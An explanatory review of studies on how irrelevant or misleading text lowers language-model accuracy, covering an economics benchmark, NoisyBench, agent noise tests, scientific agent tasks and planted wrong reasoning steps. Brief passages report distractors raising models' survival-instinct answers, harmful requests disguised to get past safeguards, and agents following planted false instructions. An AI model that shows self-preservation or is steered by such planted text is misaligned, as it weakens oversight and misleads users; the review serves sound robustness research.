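Most distractor tests described so far use school arithmetic, and several compare only a few models. Akimitsu (2026), in *Wrong and More Confident*, gave harder problems to many more models. The Graduate Economic Reasoning Benchmark (GERB) has sixty microeconomics problems, each in two versions, with and without one irrelevant passage. The 38 models answered both versions several times.

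The problems cover topics such as monopoly, labour supply, price ceilings and bargaining. The median length is 226 words, and the passage adds a median of 37. Every problem has a single verified answer and a worked solution. Akimitsu keeps the problems private so that they don't end up in training data, and prints no example of a passage. A much simpler problem of this kind might be:

> A bakery can sell any number of cakes at $10 each, and making q cakes costs q² dollars. *Last year it paid $12 for a sign that it cannot resell.* How many cakes should it make to earn the most?

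The answer is 5, because beyond that point an extra cake costs more to make than it brings in. The sign looks relevant because it is a cost, but the bakery has already spent that money, however many cakes it makes.

Economics suits this kind of test because a solver must first decide what situation the problem describes, for example whether a budget or a legal limit actually restricts anyone's choice. A distractor can therefore make the solver choose the wrong method before any arithmetic begins.

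### Four versions of every problem

Akimitsu asked each version with and without the closing sentence "Provide a complete explanation," which made four prompts per problem. Every model answered each prompt five times, in separate conversations, for a planned total of 60 × 4 × 38 × 5 = 45,600 responses.

All but 198 of these received a score. The other 198, which had errors or reached the length limit, were spread evenly over the four versions, and Akimitsu did not count them as wrong. The limit was 32,000 tokens in most cases, over four times the limit in Al Nazi and colleagues' Bengali tests. Unfinished answers therefore can't explain the results.

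The main judge model was xAI's Grok 4.3, which was given the correct answer and the worked solution. A simple program marked some of the short answers. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro regraded a sample and agreed with Grok on 97.6% of the answers. The drop in accuracy in that sample was 15.0 points according to one judge and 15.2 according to the other.

| | No explanation requested | Explanation requested |
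|---|---|---|
| Original | 55.2% | 62.2% |
| With the irrelevant passage | 43.6% | 49.1% |
| Drop (points) | 11.6 | 13.1 |

Averaged over both kinds of prompt, the passage lowered accuracy by 12.3 points, from 58.7% to about 46%, a relative drop of 21%. Akimitsu describes the drop as roughly a quarter of the models' accuracy, but that figure comes from dividing by 52.5%, the average over all four versions, instead of the 58.7% baseline.

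### How the regression isolates the passage's effect

A regression is an equation that divides the variation in a result among several possible causes. Akimitsu uses

y = β₁d + β₂e + β₃(d × e) + γ + α + ε.

For each response, y is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. The variable d is 1 when the passage is present, and e is 1 when the prompt includes a request for an explanation. Each model has its own γ, which is higher for stronger models, and each problem has its own α, which is higher for easier problems. The last term, ε, is the part of y that the other terms don't account for.

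Suppose the passage lowers a strong model's accuracy on an easy problem from 90% to 80%, and a weak model's accuracy on a hard problem from 30% to 20%. The model and problem effects account for the 60-point gap between the models. The ten points that both models lost are the effect of the passage, β₁.

In GERB, these adjustments barely change the estimate, because every model answered every version of every problem. Leaving out the problem effects changes it by 0.01 points, and subtracting one average from the other gives nearly the same result. Pairing the versions isolates the passage's effect, and the regression is mainly useful for calculating the margin of error.

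That margin is about ±5.3 points. Akimitsu groups the 45,402 scored responses by problem and by model because they are related, as in GSM-IC. If they were all independent, the margin would be ±0.9 points.

Some passages must have lowered accuracy far more than others, and some may not have lowered it at all. Grouping by problem alone gives a standard error of 2.56 points, which is roughly the standard deviation of the sixty individual drops divided by √60. That standard deviation is therefore about 20 points, larger than the average drop.

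Accuracy fell for 37 of the 38 models, by up to 27.3 points. The exception, Claude Sonnet 4, gained only 0.2 points. This is strong evidence that the harm isn't limited to weak models. But the 37 declines aren't independent evidence, because all the models were given the same sixty passages, and a few badly written passages could have lowered every model's score.

### Requesting an explanation

Asking for an explanation raised accuracy by 7.0 points on the original problems and by 5.5 points on those with the irrelevant passage, so the gap between them widened slightly. One might have expected the gap to narrow, because a model that sets out its steps could notice that it never uses the passage.

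In the regression, the estimated widening (β₃) is 1.4 points, with a margin of about ±2.5, so it could be due to chance. If the request narrows the gap at all, it probably does so by no more than about one point.

This test measures the effect of asking for an explanation rather than the effect of explaining. Without the request, 58.3% of responses still included an explanation, and with it, 7.2% did not. The effect of explaining could be larger than the effect of the request.

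### Models with and without a reasoning mode

Akimitsu divides the models into three groups according to how they behave when the prompt doesn't specify a reasoning setting.

| Group | Models | Original | With the passage | Drop (points) | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reason by default | 17 | 66.5% | 55.1% | 11.4 | 17% |
| Can reason, but not by default | 16 | 54.9% | 42.1% | 12.8 | 23% |
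| No reasoning mode | 5 | 44.3% | 30.4% | 13.9 | 31% |

The drops in points are similar, and Akimitsu detected no difference between them, concluding that "reasoning ability confers no protection". That conclusion is too strong, because the test may have been too imprecise to detect a difference. A similar comparison in the same study, between 16 models with downloadable weights and 21 without, has a margin of about ±4 points. The last group here has only five models, so a comparison with it is likely to be even less precise and could easily miss a real difference of several points.

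The drops look different relative to starting accuracy. Models that reason by default lost about a sixth of their correct answers, while models with no reasoning mode lost almost a third. Because the groups start more than 20 points apart, it isn't clear that percentage points are the better measure.

The group names are also easy to misread. A model counts as reasoning by default if it produces a separate stream of reasoning before its answer. Claude Opus models are in the second group because they don't do this without a special setting, but they often work through a problem step by step in the answer itself. The two groups also differ in age, size and training, so running the same models with the reasoning mode on and off would test the effect of a separate reasoning stream more directly.

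### What changes in the response

When the prompt requested an explanation, the judge model also assessed the explanation.

| Share of responses | Original | With the passage |
|---|---|---|
| Correct final answer | 62.2% | 49.1% |
| Reasoning matches the worked solution | 57.9% | 45.9% |
| Final answer follows from the reasoning | 85.9% | 84.6% |
| Includes an explanation | 93.2% | 92.4% |

Correct reasoning fell by 12 points, nearly as much as correct answers. The small changes in the other two measures were not statistically significant. In a typical failure, then, a complete explanation led logically to the wrong answer. Checking whether each step follows from the last would not catch such an error, as with the false premises in MorphoBench.

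Akimitsu concludes that the passage first corrupts the reasoning, which then produces the wrong answer. This is plausible, but the marks can't show which came first. The judge model had the correct answer, so a wrong final answer may have made it more likely to mark the reasoning as wrong. A slip in the last line of arithmetic could also make a response lose both marks. Finding the first wrong step in each response and checking whether it used anything from the passage would give better evidence.

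The claim that the passage doesn't change the form of the response also has an exception. When the prompt didn't ask for an explanation, the share of responses that included one anyway fell from 61.2% to 55.3%. Akimitsu reports this drop but doesn't explain it.

Repeating every question five times shows whether a model keeps giving the same answer. The consistency score starts at 1 and drops by 0.2 each time the answer changes from one run to the next. It stayed between 0.86 and 0.88 in all four versions, so the passage didn't make answers noticeably less stable overall.

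However, Akimitsu found that when models failed, those with no reasoning mode tended to repeat the same wrong answer, while reasoning models switched between answers. Repeating a question could therefore expose some errors in reasoning models but would miss many in the others.

Part of this difference may come from the temperature setting, which controls how randomly a model chooses its words. Akimitsu set it to zero for every model, which makes answers as repeatable as possible, but OpenAI's reasoning models and DeepSeek R1 ignore the setting. Some of the wavering may therefore be ordinary randomness that the setting reduced in the other models.

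### Problems that models rate as easy

In separate conversations, Akimitsu asked the models to rate each problem's difficulty from 1 to 10 without solving it. Akimitsu then used the ratings of the original problems, which averaged 5.9, to divide the results into four groups of model-problem pairs.

| Rating of the original problem | Original accuracy | With the passage | Drop (points) | Pairs never solved without the passage |
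|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0–4.0 (easiest) | 66.6% | 49.0% | 17.6 | 14.2% |
| 4.2–6.5 | 67.7% | 53.4% | 14.3 | 12.8% |
| 6.6–7.5 | 59.4% | 49.1% | 10.2 | 20.4% |
| 7.6–9.5 (hardest) | 38.1% | 32.0% | 6.1 | 42.3% |

The passage lowered accuracy almost three times as much on the problems that models rated easiest as on those they rated hardest. Akimitsu finds this worrying because people are least likely to check answers to problems that look routine.

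The last column complicates the comparison because a model that failed all ten attempts at an original problem, five with a request to explain and five without, can't score any lower. Such pairs make up 42.3% of the hardest group but only 14.2% of the easiest, so the hardest group has less accuracy to lose.

Akimitsu replies that the original accuracy in the hardest group, 38.1%, is well above zero, and that the pattern remains when the regression uses log-odds, a scale with no lower limit. But that 38.1% is an average that includes many pairs at exactly zero. Akimitsu accepts that neither reply answers this objection, and repeats the analysis without the pairs that models rarely solved.

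| Pairs included | Number of pairs | Drop (points) | Reduction in the drop per rating point |
|---|---|---|---|
| All with a rating | 2,157 | 12.6 | 1.8 ± 1.3 |
| Solved at least once | 1,718 | 17.1 | 1.4 ± 1.5 |
| Solved at least 20% of the time | 1,616 | 18.5 | 1.3 ± 1.6 |
| Solved at least half the time | 1,394 | 21.4 | 0.9 ± 1.9 |

Removing the rarely solved pairs increases the average drop in accuracy from 12.6 to 21.4 points, but halves the link between the drop and rated difficulty, which is no longer statistically significant. There is therefore much stronger evidence that the passage lowers accuracy than that it does so most on problems rated easy.

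The *More Confident* part of the title has weaker support. Models rated the altered problems only 0.18 points easier than the originals on average, and the difference isn't statistically significant at the 5% level (p = 0.071). They gave these ratings before solving any problems, so the ratings measure how hard a problem looks, not how confident a model is in its later answer. The original ratings correlated only weakly with accuracy (−0.185).

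### Why choosing solved problems can inflate the drop

The 21.4-point drop comes from problems that the models could solve, but choosing pairs by their original scores introduces a bias called regression to the mean. An extreme measurement is usually extreme partly by chance, so the next one tends to be closer to the average. *Assessing regression to the mean effects in health care initiatives* gives the example of blood pressure, which varies even between readings taken minutes apart. If a clinic treats only patients with a high first reading, their average reading will probably fall even if the treatment does nothing.

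The same thing can happen with solved problems. Suppose many pairs each have a 10% chance of success, with or without the passage. If the attempts are independent, the chance of failing all ten is 0.9¹⁰, or 35%. Leaving out the pairs that failed every time raises the average original accuracy to 0.10/0.65, or about 15%. The remaining pairs' accuracy with the passage is still 10%, so accuracy appears to drop by about five points even though the passage had no effect.

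The bias gets worse as the measure used for selection gets noisier. *Regressive research*, an article about experiments on unconscious perception, describes the extreme case, an awareness test that works no better than a coin toss. The participants it labels "unaware" would perform just like everyone else, and a researcher might wrongly conclude that they had perceived something unconsciously.

Language models show a similar pattern when nobody adds any text. In *Beyond the Mean*, Cacioli (2026) asked two versions of Meta's Llama model the same 2,000 multiple-choice questions, ten times each. The newer version was 1.6 points more accurate overall. Leaving out questions that both versions always got right, there were 187 that the older version got right at least 80% of the time. The newer version did reliably worse on 105 of these and reliably better on none. The older version rarely got another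 454 right, and the newer one improved on 163 of those and got worse on none. Real differences between the two versions contributed to these changes, and a score near 0 or 1 has little room to move further in the same direction. But anyone who looked only at the questions the older version did well on would have thought the newer one was worse.

GERB's figures show signs of the bias. Accuracy on a never-solved pair can rise, but Akimitsu treats the pair as adding a zero to the average because its accuracy can't fall. The pairs solved at least once make up 79.8% of the scored responses and lost 17.1 points, which alone would have lowered the overall average by 13.6 points. The overall drop was only 12.6 points, so the other 20.2% must have gained about five points. This means that with an irrelevant passage added, the models solved about one in twenty attempts at problems they had never solved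 without it.

Bad luck in some of the ten failures would be a simpler explanation than passages that happened to help. If so, the successes among the remaining pairs included some good luck, and the 17.1-point drop is too large. If the never-solved pairs had stayed at zero, the overall drop of 12.6 points would imply a drop of 15.8 for the others. The same calculation for every pair solved less than half the time gives an average gain of about 3.5 points, so the 21.4-point figure is probably too large as well.

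The headline drop of 12.3 points doesn't have this problem, because it includes every pair regardless of score. But comparing each problem with itself doesn't remove the bias once pairs are selected by score. *Considerations for Issues of Regression to the Mean and Contextual Effects* says that regression to the mean should affect both conditions similarly in medical trials where each patient receives both the treatment and the control. In Akimitsu's restricted samples, though, whether a pair stays in depends on its control result, so the luck affects only one side of the comparison.

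The bias also makes the link with rated difficulty harder to interpret. It is likely to be strongest among the problems rated hardest, where the restriction removes the most pairs, so it would inflate their drop the most. The restricted samples may therefore understate the link, while the full sample may exaggerate it.

A leave-out analysis would help by using some attempts to choose the pairs and others to measure the drop. For example, Akimitsu could select pairs that a model solved in the first two runs and calculate their original accuracy from the other three, so that luck in the first two runs would not raise the baseline. Akimitsu says that the supplement reports "leave-out versions" in full, but the published tables contain only the restricted samples, which use the same attempts for both purposes.

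### Length, distraction or a changed problem

An irrelevant passage also makes a problem longer. The median passage adds 37 words to a problem of 226, about 16%, and Akimitsu didn't test a neutral passage of the same length. The 12.3-point drop may therefore be partly due to the extra length and not only to the distracting content.

Such a short passage seems unlikely to lower accuracy this much through its length alone, since the topic of the added sentence had a large effect in GSM-IC. *Lost in the Noise* (2026) reports that models reasoned for longer, and less accurately, when distractors were more similar to the question, but that longer distractors didn't lengthen the responses. Neither result comes from GERB's problems, so we can't tell from them how much of its 12.3-point drop each cause explains.

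*The First Drop of Ink* (2026), a study of distractors in long contexts, has the kind of control that GERB lacks. It compares difficult distractors with filler that repeats a sentence about green grass, and keeps both at about 100 to 150 tokens. GERB could add a third version of each problem with 37 words about the exam room. If accuracy on that version matched the baseline, the whole drop would be due to the content of the passages.

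The content of the passages may also be more relevant than intended. In the cake problem, the sign clearly has no effect on how many cakes to make. But if the question asked for the bakery's profit, a careful solver could reasonably wonder whether to subtract the $12, or assume that an exam question would mention it only if it mattered. Akimitsu states that the passages change neither the answer nor the method, but readers can't check this without requesting the private problems.

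Other collections of distractors have done poorly in such checks. In *Many Perturbations, Shared Failure Dynamics* (2026), a preliminary AI-assisted audit judged that only 61 of 100 questions with a red herring preserved the original task, and the auditing models in *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* were stricter still. Those distractors came from different sources, so their failure rates may not apply to GERB. But as with MorphoBench's obscured cues, a minority of flawed questions could account for the whole drop in accuracy. Thirteen of the sixty would be enough if they were of average difficulty and no model gave the expected answer to any of them.

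The wide variation between problems would fit that explanation, but it could also arise if all sixty passages were valid and some were much more tempting than others. An independent economist could help decide between the two explanations by solving the altered problems without seeing the answers, starting with those where accuracy fell most.

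## Distractors in retrieved documents, chat histories and agent work

The irrelevant passages in Akimitsu's economics problems had a median length of 37 words. A model that works from search results or answers late in a long chat may face thousands of irrelevant words. *Lost in the Noise* introduced NoisyBench in January 2026 to test models under those conditions. It places long distractors in front of questions from eleven existing datasets.

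| Group | Datasets | What the model has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | SealQA, MultihopRAG, Musique | Answer questions from documents |
| Reasoning | AIME 2025, GPQA-Diamond, BBEH-Mini | Solve competition mathematics, graduate-level science questions and logic puzzles |
| Alignment | Two sets on self-awareness and survival instinct, and BBQ | Avoid unwanted attitudes and social bias |
| Tool use | The retail and airline parts of TauBench | Handle customers' requests with software tools |

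Each question has four versions: the original, one with 100 random documents, one with 20 random chat histories, and one with a hard negative. Most distractors are longer than 12,000 tokens, except on AIME 2025.

### Writing and checking the hard negatives

The retrieval datasets already contained hard negatives. For the other datasets, Gemini-2.5-Pro was prompted to write a long document on the question's topic that would make the problem harder without changing the answer, for instance by echoing "typical pitfalls, or near-miss reasoning". A document that does this is close to a misleading hint.

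The researchers then had a model check each hard negative twice, first for whether it left the question unchanged and then for whether it gave away the answer. The checks removed 2.7% of the questions, leaving 2,766. The auditing models in *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* rejected a far larger share. The distractors there came from a different source, but the NoisyBench checks also have a flaw. Their prompts describe a distractor as an incorrect answer option and include checks such as whether it is a date when the correct answer is a date. These checks make sense for multiple-choice options but not for long documents.

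Such checks can miss added text that supports a wrong answer, as in one example from BBQ. Many BBQ questions leave out information that a model might fill in with a stereotype. In this example, Noor Al-Mutairi and Miguel Aguilar refuse to sign a permission slip at their children's school, and the question is which of them strictly obeys their husband. The correct answer is "Not enough info", but the model chose Noor. Judging by the model's reasoning, the hard negative included a story in which Noor listened to her husband and accepted his view. The model's answer fits a stereotype, but the story also supplied some evidence for it.

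The prompt may also have encouraged this. When the model got the same question without a distractor, it restated its instructions and included the claim that each document advocated one of the options. If the prompt did describe the documents that way, a model had some reason to rely on them.

### The reasoning datasets

The table shows scores on the original questions and with hard negatives.

| Model | AIME 2025 | GPQA-Diamond | BBEH-Mini |
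|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 87.7 → 83.2 | 84.4 → 69.8 | 70.2 → 35.2 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 73.3 → 70.0 | 79.0 → 68.2 | 51.2 → 30.8 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 93.0 → 90.0 | 78.2 → 73.2 | 53.0 → 33.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 76.0 → 41.4 | 81.6 → 76.3 | 55.3 → 39.6 |
| Qwen3-30B | 56.0 → 45.2 | 71.0 → 60.3 | 34.3 → 21.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | 82.7 → 59.3 | 66.7 → 60.7 | 33.5 → 23.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 41.0 → 26.7 | 30.0 → 27.4 | 17.2 → 9.6 |

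AIME 2025 has only 30 questions, so Gemini-2.5-Pro's drop of 4.5 points is little more than one question. The distractors for this dataset were also noticeably shorter, which may be why three models lost so little. DeepSeek-R1 lost far more, 35 points, but its score of 41.4 could be a copying error because it is identical to the model's SealQA score with hard negatives.

Gemini-2.5-Pro lost half its accuracy on BBEH-Mini when given hard negatives. It scored 35.2 with them, compared with 66.3 with random documents and 58.5 with random chats. The type of distractor mattered much less on GPQA, where it scored 72.0 with either kind of random text and only about two points lower with hard negatives. One possible reason is that BBEH-Mini's puzzles depend on information in the prompt, and a model could mistake a similar-looking document for part of the puzzle.

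Mixing several types of distractor did more harm than using any single type, even when the researchers kept the total length constant, so length alone doesn't explain the results. Random chats did the most damage when they came after the question, because models tended to answer the last message in the chat instead. NoisyBench therefore puts the question last.

*Lost in the Noise* is less clear about what its scores measure. It reports that most of them are pass@k, often with k = 8, which counts a question as solved if at least one of k tries succeeds. But if the GPQA scores were pass@8, random guessing among the four options would score 90% (1 − 0.75⁸), more than any of the seven models achieved. Either the models kept repeating the same wrong answers or, more likely, the GPQA scores come from single tries. Pass@8 can hide large drops in accuracy. If a model's chance of success on each try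 fell from 80% to 40%, its pass@8 would still be 98%.

Irrelevant text doesn't always do this much harm. *The Logic Chain Breaking Point* (2026) hid a four-step chain of logical rules among a growing number of irrelevant rules. Most of the open-weight models' scores stayed stable with up to 32 irrelevant rules, and phi-4-reasoning-plus and qwen3.5-9b still scored 100% with 128. A 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 fell to 65% with 64 irrelevant rules. Neither size nor training in reasoning reliably predicted which models would stay accurate.

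### Where the 80% comes from

*Lost in the Noise* reports a drop of up to 80% in "state-of-the-art models". The exact figure is 80.6%, and it belongs to DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a small model with low scores to begin with. It is a relative drop in the harmonic mean of the eleven scores, from 32.4 to 6.3. For scores s₁ to s₁₁, the harmonic mean is

H = 11 / (1/s₁ + 1/s₂ + … + 1/s₁₁).

A harmonic mean is calculated from the sum of the scores' reciprocals, so a single score near zero can dominate it. This model's score on TauBench's retail tasks fell from 10.2 to 0.8. The reciprocal of 0.8 is 1.25, which is 72% of the 1.74 total for all eleven datasets. Without the retail tasks, the harmonic mean would fall by 51% instead of 80.6%.

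The arithmetic mean, which gives every lost point the same weight, falls from 48.5 to 26.8, a relative drop of 45%. The drops for the other models are also smaller on this measure:

| Model | Relative drop, harmonic mean | Relative drop, arithmetic mean |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 81% | 45% |
| Qwen3-4B | 44% | 36% |
| Qwen3-30B | 40% | 36% |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 38% | 29% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 35% | 26% |
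| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 34% | 25% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 30% | 21% |

The choice of average can also distort comparisons between distractors. For the small DeepSeek model, random documents appear to do more than twice as much harm as random chats on the harmonic mean (64% against 29%), but almost the same harm on the arithmetic mean (25% against 23%).

The researchers also claim that random distractors alone can make a model misaligned, but the BBQ drops they cite as evidence occurred with hard negatives, according to their results table. With hard negatives, Gemini-2.5-Pro fell from 94.0 to 60.5 and DeepSeek-R1 from 93.0 to 33.7. With random documents, the models scored 90.0 and 87.0, and with random chats 84.0 and 85.0.

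Other results support the claim better. Random chats lowered Gemini-2.5-Pro's score on the survival-instinct questions from 84.4 to 53.7. But random text didn't make models less safe in every respect. On two sets of harmful requests disguised to get past a model's safeguards, random documents raised Gemini-2.5-Pro's average refusal rate from 38.1% to 49.0%.

### Agents that depend on tools

An agent is a system in which a model works through a task in several steps and can use software tools. NoisyBench tested agents with tools such as document search and a calculator. The agents did better than the same models without tools on the original questions, but worse when any of the three types of distractor was added.

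Since the researchers kept the models the same and changed the set-up, this is fair evidence that their agent set-up caused the extra harm. Their explanation is less certain. They suggest that agents rely too readily on tool outputs, carry early mistakes into later steps, and search again with queries that the distractors have distorted. Removing the distractors from the tool outputs but leaving them in the prompt would help to separate these causes, but they don't report such a test.

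*AgentNoiseBench* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 models on agent tasks, altering either the user's messages or the replies from tools. On τ²-Bench, the successor to TauBench, GPT-5.2's score fell from 81% to 72% with altered messages and to 61% with altered tool replies. Only some of the alterations were distractors. Others made a tool fail, return incomplete data or give false information, and the main scores combine them all.

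The results also allow a more direct test of reasoning modes than Akimitsu's comparison of different groups of models, because eight models appear both with and without a reasoning mode. Altered tool replies lowered these models' τ²-Bench scores by the same average of 22.9 points in both modes, from 69% to 46% with reasoning and from 62% to 39% without. But Claude 4.5 Sonnet lost less with reasoning (16 points) than without (23), while Qwen3-Max lost more (31 points with reasoning and 23 without).

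### Does longer reasoning cause the errors?

To see how accuracy varied with the length of the reasoning, the NoisyBench researchers collected five answers to each question and sorted them by length. On the original questions, the longer answers were more accurate on some datasets and less accurate on others. With hard negatives, they were less accurate on every dataset tested.

Differences in question difficulty can't explain this, because every question contributes one answer to each length group. But if a model makes a reasoning mistake on one attempt, it may write more while trying to correct it. The mistake would then cause both the extra length and the wrong answer.

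The method comes from Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*. They also controlled reasoning length directly by prompting for different amounts of reasoning, and compared the results with the natural variation among five answers. One of their tests asks a trivial question whose answer is always 2, such as how many animals you have if you have a cat and a dog, and surrounds it with irrelevant statistics.

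| Model | When the prompt requested more reasoning | When answers were naturally longer |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | Fell from nearly 100% to about 85–90% | Similar fall |
| DeepSeek R1 | Little change | Fell from 70% to 30% with five distractors |
| o3 | Little change | Slight fall |

The controlled test is evidence that asking Claude Opus 4 for more reasoning caused errors. It doesn't quite show that the length of the reasoning caused them, because the prompts included phrases such as "think harder", which could suggest that the question was difficult. For DeepSeek R1, the large fall in accuracy disappeared when the prompt set the amount of reasoning, so its long answers may have resulted from confusion rather than caused it.

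The effect also depended on the distractor. When the irrelevant material was code, o3 became more accurate with a larger reasoning budget. Gema and colleagues found no general decline on standard arithmetic sets, including GSM8K and the distractor problems in GSM-IC. The NoisyBench study used only the sorting method, so its results can't show that longer reasoning caused the errors.

In another test, Gema and colleagues wrote trivial questions that resembled famous puzzles. One mentions a room of people and the chance that two of them share a birthday, then asks how many rooms there are. The answer is 1, but models often recognised the birthday paradox and tried to apply its complicated solution. When the prompt set the amount of reasoning, adding more distractors tended to *raise* accuracy, especially for o3. Gema and colleagues suggest that the extra text made the famous puzzle harder to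 recognise, so the models paid more attention to the actual question.

### Attention to the distractors

When a language model produces a token, attention weights control how much it draws on each earlier token. *Lost in the Noise* compares these weights in right and wrong answers to Gema and colleagues' counting questions. In the wrong answers, the model gave high weights to the distractors far more often.

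This is a correlation, measured in one model with 4 billion parameters. Attention to a distractor may cause the model to use it, but the attention may also be a result of the model copying a number from the distractor, since copying requires attending to that number. A more direct test would be to weaken the attention to distractors as the model writes and check whether its answers improve.

Evidence from images has the same limitation. In *Are Reasoning Vision-Language Models Robust to Semantic Visual Distractions?* (2026), models trained to reason generally mentioned distractors more often than the models they were built from, and more of those mentions came in wrong answers. These mentions show that the distractor was part of the reasoning, but not that the model would have answered correctly without it.

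NoisyBench did change the distractors in a test of uncertainty, adding up to ten hard negatives to a question and measuring entropy, which is higher when a model spreads its probability over many possible next tokens. Entropy rose steadily with the number of hard negatives, so the added text made the models less certain. This doesn't establish that uncertainty caused the wrong answers.

### Rewarding models for finding useful information

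The same researchers tried several ways to make models more resistant to distractors. Instructions in the prompt rarely helped much, and training on example answers usually lowered accuracy. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers it produces, worked better.

A model can earn a reward for correct final answers by luck or from memory, without finding the useful information in the prompt. *Lost in the Noise* therefore adds a second reward, the Rationale-Aware Reward (RARE). The model has to copy or paraphrase the useful information between two tags, and it receives the extra reward only if a judge model finds that this text matches a reference.

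These are the arithmetic means of the eleven scores with hard negatives:

| Model | Before training | Reward for answers | Reward for answers and RARE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 34.4 | 40.8 | 42.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 26.8 | 39.7 | 42.4 |
| Qwen3-30B | 50.3 | 50.8 | 52.7 |

RARE added two to three points for each model. For the two smaller models, most of the improvement came from the ordinary reward for correct answers. The share of reasoning that distractors led off track also fell during training with RARE, as expected if the reward worked as intended. But the published scores have no margins of error, and another training run might give a different result.

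The harmonic mean makes some of the gains look much larger. The small DeepSeek model's reported 306% improvement depends heavily on its retail score, which rose from 0.8 to 7.2. For Qwen3-4B with random documents, the reported 55% gain seems to be a mistake. The published harmonic mean after training with RARE is 55.5, but the eleven scores in that row give 44.7, a gain of 25%.

Qwen3-4B's score before training is also puzzlingly low, at 14.4 on AIME 2025 with hard negatives, compared with 59.3 in the main results. The researchers may have used a different version of the model or a shorter limit on its answers. Training with RARE raised the score to 25.5, still less than half the main result, so some of the gain could come from recovering an ability the model already had under other settings.

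### Scientific agents in 2026

NoisyBench tested models from 2025. In September 2026, Lyu, Ma and colleagues tested eight newer models, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5, in *The Marathon of Scientific Reasoning*. They turned 620 problems in biology, chemistry, mathematics and physics into tasks of 3 to 13 turns, in which later turns depend on earlier results. In the main test, they altered one turn of each task and ran the original and altered versions separately, three times each.

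| Stage | Alteration | Average drop (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding | Different scientific terms | 5.2 |
| | Different units | 5.5 |
| | Different or ambiguous symbols | 5.6 |
| | A needed condition left out | 21.5 |
| Evidence | False premise | 25.6 |
| | Wrong citation | 11.2 |
| | Corrupted data | 44.5 |
| | Conflicting sources | 5.7 |
| Reasoning | Contradiction of an earlier step | 51.4 |
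| | Correlation presented as causation | 66.7 |
| | Unsuitable method suggested | 34.0 |
| Conclusion | Pressure to leave out uncertainty | 9.7 |
| | Pressure from an authority | 53.4 |

Averaged by stage and model, the drops were 9.4 points for understanding, 21.7 for evidence, 50.7 for reasoning and 31.5 for conclusions. Most of these alterations are closer to misleading hints, false statements or missing information than to distractors. The largest drops came from alterations that pushed the agent towards a particular error.

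Some of the printed examples leave doubt about what the agent should have done. In one task, the agent estimates the possible error in a cone's volume and works out that the height contributes 10π/3 cubic centimetres. A later turn includes a claim that a worksheet records 20π/3 and an instruction to use the recorded value. The agent does so and gets the wrong total. It should have pointed out the contradiction, but it was following an instruction.

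In another example, the task is to date a piece of fossil wood from its radioactivity, but the altered version omits the radioactivity of living wood. The agent assumes 15.0 decays per minute instead of the original 15.3, and gets 15,200 years instead of 15,400. An agent that declined to give a date would also fail, because Lyu and colleagues require the final answer to match the original.

They also require both Claude Opus 5 and human annotators to judge the solution scientifically valid, so the agent gets no credit when the two disagree. This would exaggerate the drops if altered tasks led to more disagreements.

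#### When the better model loses more

Lyu and colleagues conclude that higher accuracy on the original tasks doesn't guarantee robustness. Their main example is the false premise:

| Model | Original | With a false premise | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 96.4% | 65.4% | 31.1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 94.8% | 73.5% | 21.3 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 89.1% | 72.2% | 16.9 |

GPT-5.6 had the highest original accuracy of the three models and the lowest accuracy with a false premise, so its larger drop isn't just a result of starting higher. But models with higher original accuracy don't always lose more. When the alteration contradicted an earlier step, GPT-5.6 started lower than GPT-5.5 (88.6% against 93.1%) but lost slightly more (57.0 points against 54.9).

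#### How errors spread

Alterations sometimes did harm only later. After a wrong citation, 74% of the failures appeared at least two turns later, when the agent used the information. Of the errors that spread beyond the turn where they first appeared, 82.9% were still present at the end of the task.

Agents also kept working as if nothing were wrong. Corrupted data lowered task accuracy by 44.5 points, but the share of turns in which agents moved the task forward fell by only 2.1 points. In the paper's example, one genetic variant is mislabeled in a table. The agent counts the variants correctly from that table but reports a difference of 6.1 percentage points between two groups instead of 22.8. It could have caught the mistake only if another part of the data still showed the right label.

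Lyu and colleagues also tested two and three occurrences of the alterations that could be repeated. With contradictions of earlier steps, the average drop in accuracy rose from 59.2 points with one occurrence to 74.1 with two and 76.2 with three. With unsuitable methods, it rose from 44.8 to 74.4 and then fell slightly to 72.5. In both cases the third occurrence added little or no harm, partly because accuracy was already too low to fall much further.

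## A wrong first step or a wrong suggested answer

The alterations that did the most harm to Lyu and colleagues' scientific agents pushed them towards a particular error. Two other designs do this more directly. One inserts an error into the model's own reasoning and lets the model continue from there, and the other suggests a specific wrong answer.

### A wrong first step: LaBoR

For the baker problem, the first design would begin the model's solution with "First, I add 6 and 8 to get 14." The mistake then looks like the model's own, and the design tests whether the model recovers from it.

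Liao, Chen and colleagues (2025) introduced a benchmark of this kind, called LaBoR, in *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning*. They had noticed that solutions with a wrong first step usually ended in a wrong answer. For one small DeepSeek model, the correlation between a correct first step and a correct final answer was 0.60. But a hard problem can cause both mistakes. They also counted a first step as wrong if the model gave a wrong answer when forced to stop there, so an incomplete step could count as wrong. Planting a wrong step is a better test of whether the first mistake causes the second.

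The final set has 53 mathematics questions, chosen from 667 candidates partly because models had failed on them before. Each question comes with a first step that contains one or more errors.

The researchers plant the step by writing it directly after the marker that opens the model's reasoning. This requires control over the raw text that the model continues, which they have when they run an open model themselves. The closed models (o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) didn't allow this, so Liao and colleagues pasted the step into the prompt and asked the model to treat it as its own reasoning and continue. A closed model that keeps the error may therefore just be following instructions.

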